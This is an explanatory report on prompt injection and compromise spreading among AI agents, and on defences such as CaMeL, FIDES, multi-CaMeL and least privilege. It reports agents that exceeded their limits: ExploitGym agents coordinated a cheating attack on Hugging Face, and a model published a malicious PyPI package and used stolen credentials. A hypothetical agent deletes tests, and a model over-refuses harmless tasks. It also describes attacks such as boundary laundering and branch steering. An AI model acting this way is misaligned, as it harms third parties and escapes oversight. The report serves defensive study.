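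These worms persist in a similar way to AgentWorm, but AgentWorm needed a model to follow the text in its instruction file. Here, the assistant's program reads the settings and starts the malware directly, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection would have given no protection. The hundreds of affected packages and repositories therefore aren't evidence that planted text spreads easily between agents. They do show that attackers have found an agent's persistent state to be a good hiding place, and that one campaign can reach many organisations, including a leading AI developer.

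Security software may be slow to recognise malicious settings. Google Cloud describes a malicious settings file that no scanner flagged for several days after someone submitted it to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many scanners. Analysts have since linked the file to an attacker they were already tracking.

In an earlier attack, malware did give instructions to the models. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* explains that attackers released malicious updates to popular packages, including one called nx, and stole thousands of developers' credentials. The malware checked the machine for assistants based on Claude, Gemini or Amazon's Q so it could use them to look for secrets. The attackers controlled a program on the machine before they used the assistant, whereas prompt injection starts with the assistant.

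### Twelve hundred agents at OpenAI

The best-documented case of agents influencing each other on a large scale involved no outside attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program through one particular weakness. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into in the required way, and many agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Some discovered they could leave messages for each other.

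*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The three investigated on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and spent six days at OpenAI. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on the same unreleased research model, and almost all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

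Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted on the board, and after six hours 76 had. The board worked as a hub, like the hypothetical company's notes file, because each newcomer could read what all the others had written. On 11 July, one agent confirmed a way to obtain data from Hugging Face's servers, and within hours the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. Agents that discovered the board that day usually joined the attack soon afterwards.

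Some agents became coordinators. One sent about 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods, and the agents that accepted its tasks often passed parts of them on to others. Nine of 30 randomly selected agents had received work that could be traced back to it. Other agents, not this coordinator, led the attack on Hugging Face.

Orders were only part of the reason agents joined. The investigators used a model to classify the reasons expressed by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and each agent could have more than one reason.

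| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the test's scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Access to shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most of these agents apparently joined because they expected the attack to help with their own tasks, so stopping the coordinators might not have stopped the attack. The 11 most important coordinators had all stopped running by early on 12 July, and the attack then faded. But many other agents stopped at the same time, for reasons the investigators could not determine, so it is unclear whether the loss of the coordinators ended the attack.

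### The agents that declined

One agent recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part. Another continued but avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed another agent's proposal to email the owner of a private dataset, and the other agent complied. Messages between agents could therefore spread restraint as well as misconduct. In *Mind Viruses*, warned agents likewise persuaded infected ones to clean up their files.

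These were exceptions. Many agents noted that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely changed what they did. One reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. The investigators searched all the available records and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person or reporting the activity outside the board, and none did so.

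### Why the case bears on manipulation

Much of the agents' work was based on a false belief that a scoring program would examine how they had reached their answers. They had concluded this from a paper about ExploitGym, but OpenAI hadn't set up any such check. Agents repeated the claim to newcomers, and it became a major reason for the agents' interest in Hugging Face, where they hoped to learn how the scoring worked. Nobody planted the claim, but an attacker who could post on the board might have been able to spread a different one in the same way.

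The board also had no reliable record of who had written what. One agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an action it hadn't intended. Some agents then started signing their messages cryptographically, and by the end of 13 July at least 19 had published keys for checking their signatures. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking it.

The 90% participation rate is a poor estimate of *p*, the chance that a contact passes on a compromise. The agents shared a goal before they communicated, and attacking Hugging Face seemed to serve it. Most ran on the same model, and an OpenAI researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some situations. For the test, OpenAI had also turned off some safeguards against hacking. A message that asked agents to work against their own tasks might have spread much less.

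Some agents did not need to learn the behaviour from others. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI investigated and moved to a new system, which it says erased an earlier message board. By 8 July, new agents that had never seen the old messages were communicating again. Deleting stored text can remove a planted instruction, but it won't stop agents from reinventing an idea that their model and task both make likely.

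The agents reached other organisations' systems within days. SC Media reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and reached private repositories and credentials. They had also taken over a cloud machine that another organisation was renting. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, two days after the main attack began.

Wijk and colleagues had more than a thousand very long records, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading. The model was one of the two under investigation, and they found its analysis often unreliable. They had little time to check the table's classifications by hand. The rough scale and timing of the spread are better established than the reasons for the agents' behavior.

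### A package published by Claude

An agent can also harm outsiders without help from other agents. During a security test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 found instructions to install a package that didn't exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. According to Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, the model created a malicious package with that name for the test's systems to install, but published it on the real PyPI. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

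One downstream system was a security company's automated scanner, which routinely installs new packages, including suspicious ones, to examine them. The package sent out the scanner's credentials, and Claude used them to get further into the company's network.

As in the documentation case, a missing package made this possible, but this time an agent claimed the package's name. The package affected 15 systems in an hour, even though it was new and nobody had advertised it. But the case isn't evidence of manipulation, because the instructions were part of the test and no outsider had altered them.

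AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* ("Gemini AI agents bypassed protection and attacked a real site") reports a later incident that also involved an impossible task. The research company Trajectory Labs asked agents for the answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist and repeatedly told them not to give up. On 20 October 2026, about 40 of the agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, which owns the benchmark named in the task. Epoch noticed the activity and set up a channel for the agents to contact its staff. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this independently.

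Small failures can continue for weeks. TechRadar's *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* describes a coding assistant that sent a company's passwords to an outside AI service in ten sessions over three weeks. Nobody had planted anything malicious, but the project's instructions had directed the assistant to a file that held one password it needed and several it didn't.

### How common are these incidents?

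Counts of incidents depend heavily on what qualifies as one. Știrile ProTV's *Atacuri cibernetice cu ajutorul IA. 14 companii, vizate în două săptămâni* ("AI-assisted cyberattacks: 14 companies targeted in two weeks") cites a website that has recorded dozens of unintended cyberattacks by AI systems in 2026. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking into tens of thousands of breaches in which their own agents played a part. The larger figure is tentative and may include many minor violations. Neither figure measures how often outsiders manipulate agents.

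In another kind of attack, an unknown person removed the restrictions from a DeepSeek model and used it to attack the 14 companies in the Romanian headline. The agent did what its operator wanted, so the case shows how useful an agent can be to a criminal, but not how a compromise spreads from one system to another.

Evidence on planted instructions suggests growing interest but limited known harm. An August 2026 SC Media article by a Sophos employee said that no widely understood, company-wide catastrophe of this kind had yet occurred, and that the best-known examples were still researchers' demonstrations. It also cited a Google study of public web pages that found 32% more malicious attempts in February 2026 than in November 2025. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for these attacks.

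Ox Security examined 542,207 software components between July and October and flagged some as suspicious. It found prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions in 22% of the flagged MCP servers and 26% of the flagged skills, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*. None of the flagged skills ran code on installation, so a scanner that looks only for that behaviour would miss them. Because these percentages cover only flagged components, the affected ones may be a very small part of the total. The percentages also don't show whether any agent followed the injected instructions.

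Later reports describe more incidents, but none involves large-scale harm from planted instructions that would overturn the August assessment. David Kasabji of the technology company Conscia says in ITPro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that attackers don't yet use poisoned memories widely and that most examples still come from researchers. He expects attackers to adopt the technique as a way to stay in a system unnoticed.

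Known cases probably understate the problem, partly because a planted memory may have no effect for weeks and investigators may classify the result as something else. If the stranger's download address had reached the hypothetical company's customers, the company would probably have reported a malicious component in a software update. It would have reported planted text as the cause only if someone had traced the address back through the source code, the task list and the notes file to one customer's email.

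## Can a system be designed so that untrusted text cannot direct its actions?

Even a model that rarely follows planted text may do so at some point in a long task. Developers can build the rest of the system so that the model can do little harm when this happens. Some security specialists doubt that developers can do this without giving up most of what makes agents useful.

### The case against

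Raghavan and Schneier set out the pessimistic view in their 2025 essay on Schneier on Security. They say prompt injection works because nothing in a model's input reliably marks which words have authority. An attacker can copy the special markers that developers put around outside text, and can claim a higher rank if the model is trained to rank its instructions. If developers add a second model as a defense, an attacker can try to fool that one too.

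Checking the text for planted instructions is also hard, because they are written in the same ordinary language as the real instructions the model is built to follow. Hostile software is easier to scan for because it often looks different from legitimate software. A second model that checks the input can be manipulated in the same way as the first, and a filter strict enough to catch every malicious instruction would also reject legitimate ones.

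Raghavan and Schneier conclude that an agent can be any two of fast, smart and secure, but not all three. If it is fast and smart, it acts on inputs that nobody has verified. If it is smart and secure, it has to wait while something other than AI checks everything. If it is fast and secure, it has to rely on models with deliberately limited abilities.

Ye and colleagues' work on role confusion suggests that the style of a text partly determines how much authority models give it, and Nasr and colleagues reported in 2025 that attackers who adapt to a defence can defeat many filters and training-based defences. These findings are weaker evidence that whole systems can't be protected, because ordinary code can perform checks without a model or a slow human reader. Code can't tell whether a sentence is malicious, but it can record where the sentence came from and almost instantly prevent it from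 determining the system's actions, however it is worded. The practical question is how much ability an agent loses under these restrictions, which researchers can measure.

### One model to plan and another to read

In 2023, the software developer Simon Willison proposed splitting an agent into two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but is never given untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools.

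Suppose an employee asks for a brochure to be emailed to the address given in a customer's letter. The privileged model has the quarantined model find the address. An ordinary program stores the result under a name, such as ADDRESS, and passes only that name to the privileged model. The privileged model issues a command to send the brochure to ADDRESS, and the program fills in the real address as it sends the email. If the letter contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox, the quarantined model may well be fooled, but it can only return text. The attacker has a second model to fool, as Raghavan and Schneier say, but gains much less by fooling it.

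*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while they depend on the current kind of model, so each of the paper's six patterns restricts what an agent can do.

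| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Trigger a listed action, if the attacker is the user |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Change what goes into those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a limited answer, such as yes or no | Cause a wrong answer about one document |
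| Dual LLM | Willison's division between two models | Change the text that the quarantined model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a whole program before it reads anything untrusted | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the first action, but not the reply |

Even if an agent's plan is fixed, untrusted text can still affect the data it handles. If an agent has committed only to searching for files and moving them, planted text might still make it find confidential files and move them to a public folder. Similarly, an email assistant's plan may be only to write a reply and send it, but an attacker's message could cause the quarantined model to hide private information in that reply. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that the text could also carry a further prompt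 injection to the user's co-workers. A compromise could therefore spread to another agent without changing any agent's plan. To prevent that, a system has to control the data as well as the plan.

### CaMeL: the plan as a program

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, combines the two-model division with controls on data. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), the privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, then writes a Python program. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program, calls the tools and sends any untrusted text to a quarantined model.

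The interpreter also tracks which earlier values each new value depends on. Before every tool call, it checks the values involved against a security policy. A policy might forbid the agent from emailing anything based on private data to someone who isn't authorised to read that data.

This gives the agent what security specialists call control-flow integrity. Untrusted text can affect which of the program's existing branches run, but it can't add steps to the program. If the agent planned only to read a calendar and email a summary to one named person, nothing in the calendar can make it delete files.

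*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with a sandbox. A sandbox that allows email will also allow an email full of stolen data, whereas CaMeL can check where the data in each email came from. The paper recommends replacing Python with a simpler, purpose-built language, because Python's flexibility makes it hard to work out in advance where information will go.

### FIDES: labels that follow the data

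*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a different system developed at Microsoft. Its planning model chooses one action at a time, so it can respond to some of what it learns during a task. The protection comes from labels that ordinary code attaches to every piece of data.

A label records whether the data is trusted and who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, *x* and *y*, the result is untrusted if either of them is, and

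people who may read the result = people who may read *x* ∩ people who may read *y*.

If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a text based on both.

Policies then refer to the labels. One basic policy allows an action with serious consequences only if the request for it depends entirely on trusted data. Another allows the agent to send information only to people its label permits to read it. Owners can make finer distinctions, such as requiring a trusted recipient for a message but allowing untrusted text in its body.

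If the planning model read an untrusted email, everything it did afterwards would become untrusted, and the policies would block most of its work. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted data in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name.

Sometimes the planning model needs to learn something from the hidden text. Suppose a user asks it to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. FIDES has a quarantined model read the emails and restricts its answer to yes or no. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the meeting details into another variable, and the planning model creates the event without seeing those details.

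A choice between *n* options carries log₂ *n* bits of information, so a yes-or-no answer carries one bit and a choice from eight categories carries three. That is too little to contain a new instruction. An attacker could cause a wrong answer, and perhaps put a fake meeting in the calendar, but couldn't use that answer to make the planning model email a stranger.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Many developers won't rebuild their agents around an interpreter or a system of labels. In October 2025, Meta proposed a simpler test, the Agents Rule of Two. Under this rule, an agent should have no more than two of three abilities in one session: to process untrustworthy input, to access sensitive systems or private data, and to change things or communicate with the outside world. If a task requires all three, the agent needs supervision, such as a person who approves its actions.

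The rule is easy to apply but crude, because an agent with no private data could still follow planted text and publish something false in its owner's name. The rule can also fail if a company applies it to each agent separately. At the hypothetical company, the mail agent has no access to sensitive systems and the release agent doesn't open emails, so both seem to pass if the notes file contains nothing confidential. Together they have all three properties, because the notes file carries text from one to the other.

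The company could fix this by treating a note as untrusted if any part of it came from a stranger's email. To do that, it would need to know where each note came from.

### Labels at the four-agent company

Suppose the company adds labels to all four agents and to the notes file. Its policy requires every download address in the source code to come from staff or a list of suppliers that staff maintain. When the stranger's email arrives, its text is labeled untrusted. The mail agent's note is also labeled untrusted, even though the agent wrote it in its own words, because the label depends on the source of the information.

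Staff then ask the planning agent to deal with outstanding customer problems. A quarantined model reads the note and picks a category from a fixed list, in this case "updates failing". The planning agent receives only the category and instructs the coding agent to investigate. The stranger's address remains in a labelled variable.

| Request | What it depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the download address with the one in the note | An address from a stranger's email | Blocked |
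| Replace it with an address from the supplier list | An address from staff | Allowed |
| Email staff a summary of customers' problems | A request from staff, with untrusted text in the body | Allowed, including the false claim |

The policy blocks the first request even if all four agents believe the stranger. It allows the summary because staff asked for it and need to know what customers are saying. If an employee reads the summary, believes it and types the address into a new request, the address loses its label because it now comes from a trusted user. The policy would then let the coding agent use it.

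### Agents that are secure only separately

The company can't get the same protection by installing CaMeL on each agent separately. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three separately protected agents running on GPT-5.2: an orchestrator, one that could read a database and one that could send messages. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague, and the researchers planted an instruction in the database to send the data to an outsider as well.

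The first two agents kept to their plans. But the orchestrator's program inserted the summary into its written request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and added the extra email to its plan. The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes trusted when it crosses from one agent to another.

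The paper also proves that this problem arises in any hierarchy of two or more agents in which some tool returns untrusted data. If the agent with that tool has a subordinate, it can include the data in an instruction to the subordinate. If that agent has a superior, it can return the data, and the superior can include it in the next instruction. The proof assumes only that users can ask agents to pass results along in this way, which most people want agents to do.

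Multi-CaMeL gives agents two separate channels, one for the instruction and one for data that the receiving agent's privileged model can't see. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and labels travel with the data.

The guarantee applies only to hierarchies in which each agent takes requests from a single superior. Shared files, message queues and conversations between equals are left for future work, so multi-CaMeL in its current form wouldn't cover the company's notes file. The principle behind it, that moving information to another agent should never make the information more trusted, would still apply.

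### How much usefulness is lost

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested their system on MultiAgentDojo, which they made by dividing the tools in an existing benchmark, AgentDojo, among several agents. They attempted 949 attacks for each model and each type of protection, and measured usefulness on 97 tasks without an attack.

| Model | Attacks succeed: no CaMeL | Attacks succeed: separate CaMeL | Attacks succeed: multi-CaMeL | Tasks completed: no CaMeL | Tasks completed: separate CaMeL | Tasks completed: multi-CaMeL |
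|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% | 69% | 54% | 53% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 87% | 73% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% | 78% | 38% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% | 76% | 42% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% | 28% | 13% | 7% |

Every attack that got past separate CaMeL protection involved boundary laundering, and none got past multi-CaMeL. But GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about two thirds of their usefulness. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks, which partly explains its low figures. On the other 45 tasks, its completion rate fell only from 91% to 84%.

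No attack in the benchmark worked on GPT-5.5 even without protection, so multi-CaMeL reduced its usefulness by 21 percentage points with no measurable security benefit. The researchers warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is safe, because the benchmark doesn't include attackers who adapt to their target, and participants in the public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues successfully attacked every model tested. For the strongest models, the case for multi-CaMeL therefore depends more on the proof than on these scores.

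On a second benchmark, which covers the maintenance of industrial equipment, multi-CaMeL reduced GPT-5.5's completion rate from 88% to 80% and Fable 5's from 88% to 68%. More capable models generally lost less usefulness, but not always. Most failures on the two benchmarks occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data and couldn't add a step it later needed. Sometimes an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned similar data instead, which the orchestrator's program then used.

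These experiments also used CaMeL and multi-CaMeL without security policies, so they measure only the performance lost by protecting the plan. Realistic policies would also block some legitimate actions.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with policies on the original AgentDojo benchmark, using the older GPT-4o model. They counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent, 21 on FIDES without policies and none on FIDES with them. Without attacks, the ordinary agent completed about 82% of tasks and FIDES with policies completed about 52%, weighted by the number of tasks in each part of the benchmark. The paper also reports that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent, but that agent was subject to the same policies. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, used the hidden variables better and raised the completion rate for travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

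The perfect security score depends partly on how the researchers labeled the data. They marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. An owner labeling real data doesn't know in advance where attackers will plant text.

### Agents that operate a screen

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that an agent that uses a computer through its screen can follow a plan written entirely in advance, if the plan anticipates enough of what might appear. Such agents seem least suited to this approach because they normally look at the screen before every click. In the paper's design, a privileged model that never sees the screen writes a program. The program repeatedly queries a quarantined model about what is on the screen, checks the answer against an expected condition and then follows one of several prepared branches.

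The plans become much more complicated, averaging 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches for an AgentDojo task. The protected agent used about 1.9 times as many tokens as an unprotected one. A version based on FIDES used about 29.6 times as many because it called the planning model again at every step.

The headline result is that the design retains up to 57% of a leading model's performance. That figure is based on 109 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without protection. The protected agent completed 57% of them at least once in five attempts, but only 28% on its first attempt. The first-attempt figure is closer to what a user would experience, because someone using the agent for real work might not know which of five attempts had succeeded, and a failed attempt could leave unwanted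 changes behind.

Attackers can also use what appears on the screen to influence an agent that follows a fixed plan. Many of the plans include a step for dismissing cookie notices. In one attack, the agent clicked on an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice, which took it to the attacker's website. The agent followed its plan, but the attacker had chosen where it clicked. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They tried comparing the screen with the web page's underlying code and asking a second model to check, but neither defence stopped all the attacks.

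Policies are also harder to write for agents that operate a computer by clicking on the screen. A request to send an email has a clear meaning that code can check, but a click at a certain point might close a notice, delete a file or approve a payment, and the coordinates alone don't show which.

### What the guarantees leave out

Raghavan and Schneier's trade-off is hardest to avoid in tasks that require the agent to decide what to do from what it reads. Costa and colleagues classified 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks this way, but 44% of its banking tasks and 43% of those involving the messaging service Slack. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and FIDES blocks most of these by design. Debugging is similar. The hypothetical company's coding agent has to read the library to find out why uploads crash, and what it reads has to influence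 its next step. The agent couldn't do its job under a policy that prevented this, but if the policy allowed it, the planted comment about the virus check could still mislead the agent.

False information can also do harm without changing the plan. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that emails today's schedule to the user's boss. Planted text in the calendar can't add a recipient, but it can alter the schedule.

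These designs protect only against text they treat as untrusted. Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages, the models, their standing instructions and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. A backdoor in the planning model would violate that assumption, as would a poisoned skill that the agent loads into its instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues also warn against letting an agent carry its conversation history from one request to the next, because the history may include text based on untrusted data.

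The code that enforces the rules can also contain mistakes. Garby and colleagues found in 2026 that CaMeL's interpreter sometimes labels a value as trusted even though an untrusted condition determined it. Multi-CaMeL builds on the same interpreter and has the same fault. Its proof applies to a correct implementation, and the current one is not quite correct.

Even a correct implementation of FIDES may leak information indirectly. It blocks direct flows of secret data, but someone who can see which tools the agent used may be able to infer something about that data. For example, a new calendar event reveals that one of the emails the agent read requested a meeting. Costa and colleagues accept this because a rule strict enough to prevent it would stop agents from doing much of their work.

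Finally, guaranteeing that an agent obeys its policy does little good if the policy is wrong. The company's policy stopped the stranger because somebody had thought to restrict download addresses. If it had restricted only who may publish software, the coding agent could have inserted the stranger's address, and the release agent would have had permission to publish the result.

### Use in real products

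It isn't clear how far mainstream products had adopted these designs by autumn 2026. The code for CaMeL and FIDES is public, but it is research software, and companies rarely explain how their agents work in enough detail to tell. The designs they do explain are often the opposite of these. In OpenAI's Codex, for example, as Bolin described it, the model that plans also reads the result of every tool call, so protection has to come from the model's training and from limits on what it can do.

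## How can a compromise be contained within one part of a connected system?

Containment means keeping the effects of a compromise within the component where it began. Suppose a stranger's email has given an intruder control of the hypothetical company's mail agent. The company now has to keep the intruder away from its source code, its download server and its customers' computers.

A survey by Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, offers a way to find where containment fails. It gives each connection between components a contract, which sets how much trust, authority, capability and stored information may pass through. Text can cross a connection harmlessly, and a violation occurs only when something exceeds the contract. The earliest violation is where isolation broke down. In the case of the false download address, the earliest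 violation was the mail agent's entry in the notes file, which recorded a stranger's claim as company information. The faulty release was a later effect, so a company that repaired only the release agent would leave the original weakness in place.

### What an intruder in the mail agent can reach

If the company has no protection, the intruder can read customers' mail and the whole notes file, send customers anything, and save skills for the mail agent's later sessions. They can also write notes that the other three agents will read, and so influence the source code and the software on every customer's computer. The table shows what changes if the company adopts only one measure.

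| Measure | What the intruder loses | What the intruder can still reach |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions that fit the task | Changes to download addresses, unless the task includes them | Notes file, replies to customers, the code the task covers |
| Separate identities and short-lived credentials | Other agents' logins, and any stolen login once it expires | Everything the mail agent may do, including writing notes |
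| Sandbox and network limits | Test downloads from unlisted servers | Notes file, replies, code changes that need no download |
| Files the mail agent can't rewrite | The notes file and the agent's own skills | Replies, and any other channel for reporting complaints |
| Fewer links | Direct influence on the coding and release agents | The planning agent, and the other two through it |
| Approval before publication | Releases that no person has seen | Notes, source code, replies, and a reviewer who may miss the change |
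| Automatic stop | Large numbers of notes or replies | Whatever a single note can achieve |
| Quarantine and restoration | Its hold on the company's files, once someone detects it | Customers who have already installed the release |

No single measure is enough to contain a compromise. Yang and colleagues, discussing the defences in their review, note that blocking one step of an attack doesn't protect a system if another route leads to the same harm.

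### Permissions that shrink at each delegation

Least privilege is the rule that each component has only the permissions it needs for its task. The mail agent doesn't need the whole notes file to answer a question about an order, and without access to that file, the intruder couldn't send its contents to outsiders.

The rule can also apply each time one agent gives work to another. The receiving agent then gets, at most,

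permissions the delegating agent has for this job ∩ permissions the receiving agent normally has.

Suppose staff ask the planning agent to get the upload code repaired. The coding agent can normally change any part of the program, but for this job it may change only the upload code. If it starts a helper, the helper can have no more access than the coding agent has for this job.

This wouldn't necessarily have stopped the stranger. Staff started the job in which the coding agent changed the address, and staff have permission to change anything, so the formula removes no permissions. The limit has to be based on the task and set before the planning agent reads the notes. If the notes lead that agent to conclude that the component has moved, it will include permission to change the address. Staff could set the limit themselves, or ordinary code could apply a standard limit for each type of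 job.

Yang and colleagues describe several proposals for carrying such limits through a chain of agents. One, Agentic JWT, ties each permission to the user's intent and the current workflow. They consider two problems unsolved: agents can lose a request's purpose and limits when they reword it, and authority they have already passed on is hard to withdraw.

### Identities and credentials

If all four agents share one login, the download server can't distinguish their requests, so an intruder in any of them can publish. If each agent has its own login, the server can refuse the mail agent's requests to publish, however they are worded, and the notes file can record which agent wrote each entry. On the message board that OpenAI's agents used, one agent accidentally posted under another's name, which separate logins would have prevented.

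Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen login works. If an intruder copies a credential at a random moment, a 90-day credential will work for another 45 days on average, and a 15-minute one for another seven or eight minutes. That is still enough time for a fast attack, such as the password theft that Field Effect described, which took less than two minutes. Short lifetimes also don't stop an intruder who controls the agent itself, because the agent keeps receiving new credentials until someone stops issuing them.

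An identity shows which agent sent a message but not whether someone has manipulated that agent, so the mail agent's false note would still carry a genuine signature.

### Sandboxes, network limits and protected files

A sandbox like the one that stopped AgentWorm would help less with the mail agent, because the notes file has to stay outside the sandbox so the other agents can read it.

A network limit would be more useful on the coding agent's test machine. If the machine could connect only to suppliers on the staff's list, the download from the stranger's server would fail, and so would any test that needed it. But the coding agent might then delete the failing test, as it deleted the virus check, or add the stranger's server to the list.

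The agent should therefore be unable to rewrite the files that hold the tests, the supplier list, its instructions, its skills and the records of its work. The protection has to apply to the files themselves, because restricting commands didn't stop agents from saving AgentWorm's text.

Protected files slow ordinary work because a person or another program has to approve each legitimate change. The mail agent also needs some way to report complaints. The company could give it a separate file where it can add reports but not edit old ones, as long as the other agents treat everything in that file as outside material.

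### Fewer links between agents

Through the notes file, each of the four agents can directly influence the other three, which makes 12 one-way routes. If information could pass only from mail to planning to coding to release, there would be three routes. Removing links lowers *k* in R = *k* × *p*.

If each hop succeeds 55% of the time, a claim from the mail agent reaches the release agent about 17% of the time through the chain, compared with at least 55% through the shared file. The chain may help less against a false claim that fits the agents' work, since even Xie and colleagues' meaningless codeword reached most of the agents in a chain.

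The company can treat some links differently from others. The release agent probably needs very little from the notes file, so removing its access would cause little disruption. Yang and colleagues describe a method called MESA that ranks links by their importance to security, so that an owner could protect the riskiest ones first. They note that it isn't yet clear how well such rankings carry over to other tasks, models and attacks. Removing a link also leaves in place any claims that have already passed through it.

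### Checks and automatic stops

The company can undo a change to its source code, but it can't make customers uninstall a release. Jing and colleagues recommend making agents' actions reversible where possible, and checking any action that could do serious harm against a policy before the agent takes it. The company could hold each release for a day, or send it to a few customers first.

A person approving the release needs evidence that didn't come from the agents. The release agent would describe the new version in its summary as a fix for a known problem. An ordinary program could instead compare the new version with the old one and list every changed download address and every deleted test. The company could ask for approval only when that list isn't empty, so staff wouldn't have to read every release. This comparison would have caught both the false address and the missing virus check.

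An automatic stop halts an agent when its behaviour passes a set limit. This is useful when an attack moves too fast for people to respond. In the attack on Hugging Face, most of the agents on the message board joined within hours, but a program monitoring for connections to an unapproved company could have reacted within seconds.

Limits on volume are less useful against a patient intruder. If the mail agent normally writes 20 notes a day, a limit of 40 would rarely interrupt legitimate work, but the stranger needed only one note. It would make more sense to stop the system whenever any agent tries to change a download address.

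Attackers can also trigger a stop deliberately to disrupt the company. A stranger could shut down customer service without compromising anything, just by sending enough mail to push the mail agent over its limit. Yang and colleagues cite an attack called CORBA, in which blocking behaviour spreads from agent to agent, and warn that attackers can target defensive components too. A stop should therefore halt as little as possible. For example, the company could block releases but let the mail agent keep answering customers, unless the mail agent was under suspicion.

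### The cost of making agents wary of each other

Telling agents to distrust suspicious messages is easier than rebuilding the system they belong to. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) measured how well such instructions work and how they affect cooperation. The researchers simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents, including a manager and a robot operator. After the agents had begun their normal work, the researchers sent a malicious instruction to one of the other five. The attack succeeded if any agent then ordered the robot to do something that would destroy the laboratory.

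The researchers compared two kinds of defence. One added a general warning about attacks to every agent's instructions. The other, which they called a vaccine, gave every agent a false memory of having refused a malicious request on an unrelated subject. Each came in a passive version, in which the agent only refuses, and an active version, in which it also acts to protect the others. They ran 36 simulations for each combination of model and defence.

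To measure the cost, they gave agents requests that were unusual but harmless and counted how often the agents complied. These are the averages for five OpenAI models:

| Defence | Attack failed | Agent complied with a harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive warning | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active warning | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

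The warnings made agents safer but much less cooperative. With the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, either warning stopped every attack, but compliance with harmless requests fell from 91.7% to 26.1% with the passive warning and 16.7% with the active one. The vaccines had almost no effect on compliance, so the loss of cooperation that the paper's title calls a "tax" came from the warnings. This may be because an example of an attack helps a model recognise other attacks, while a general warning leads it to treat anything unusual as an attack.

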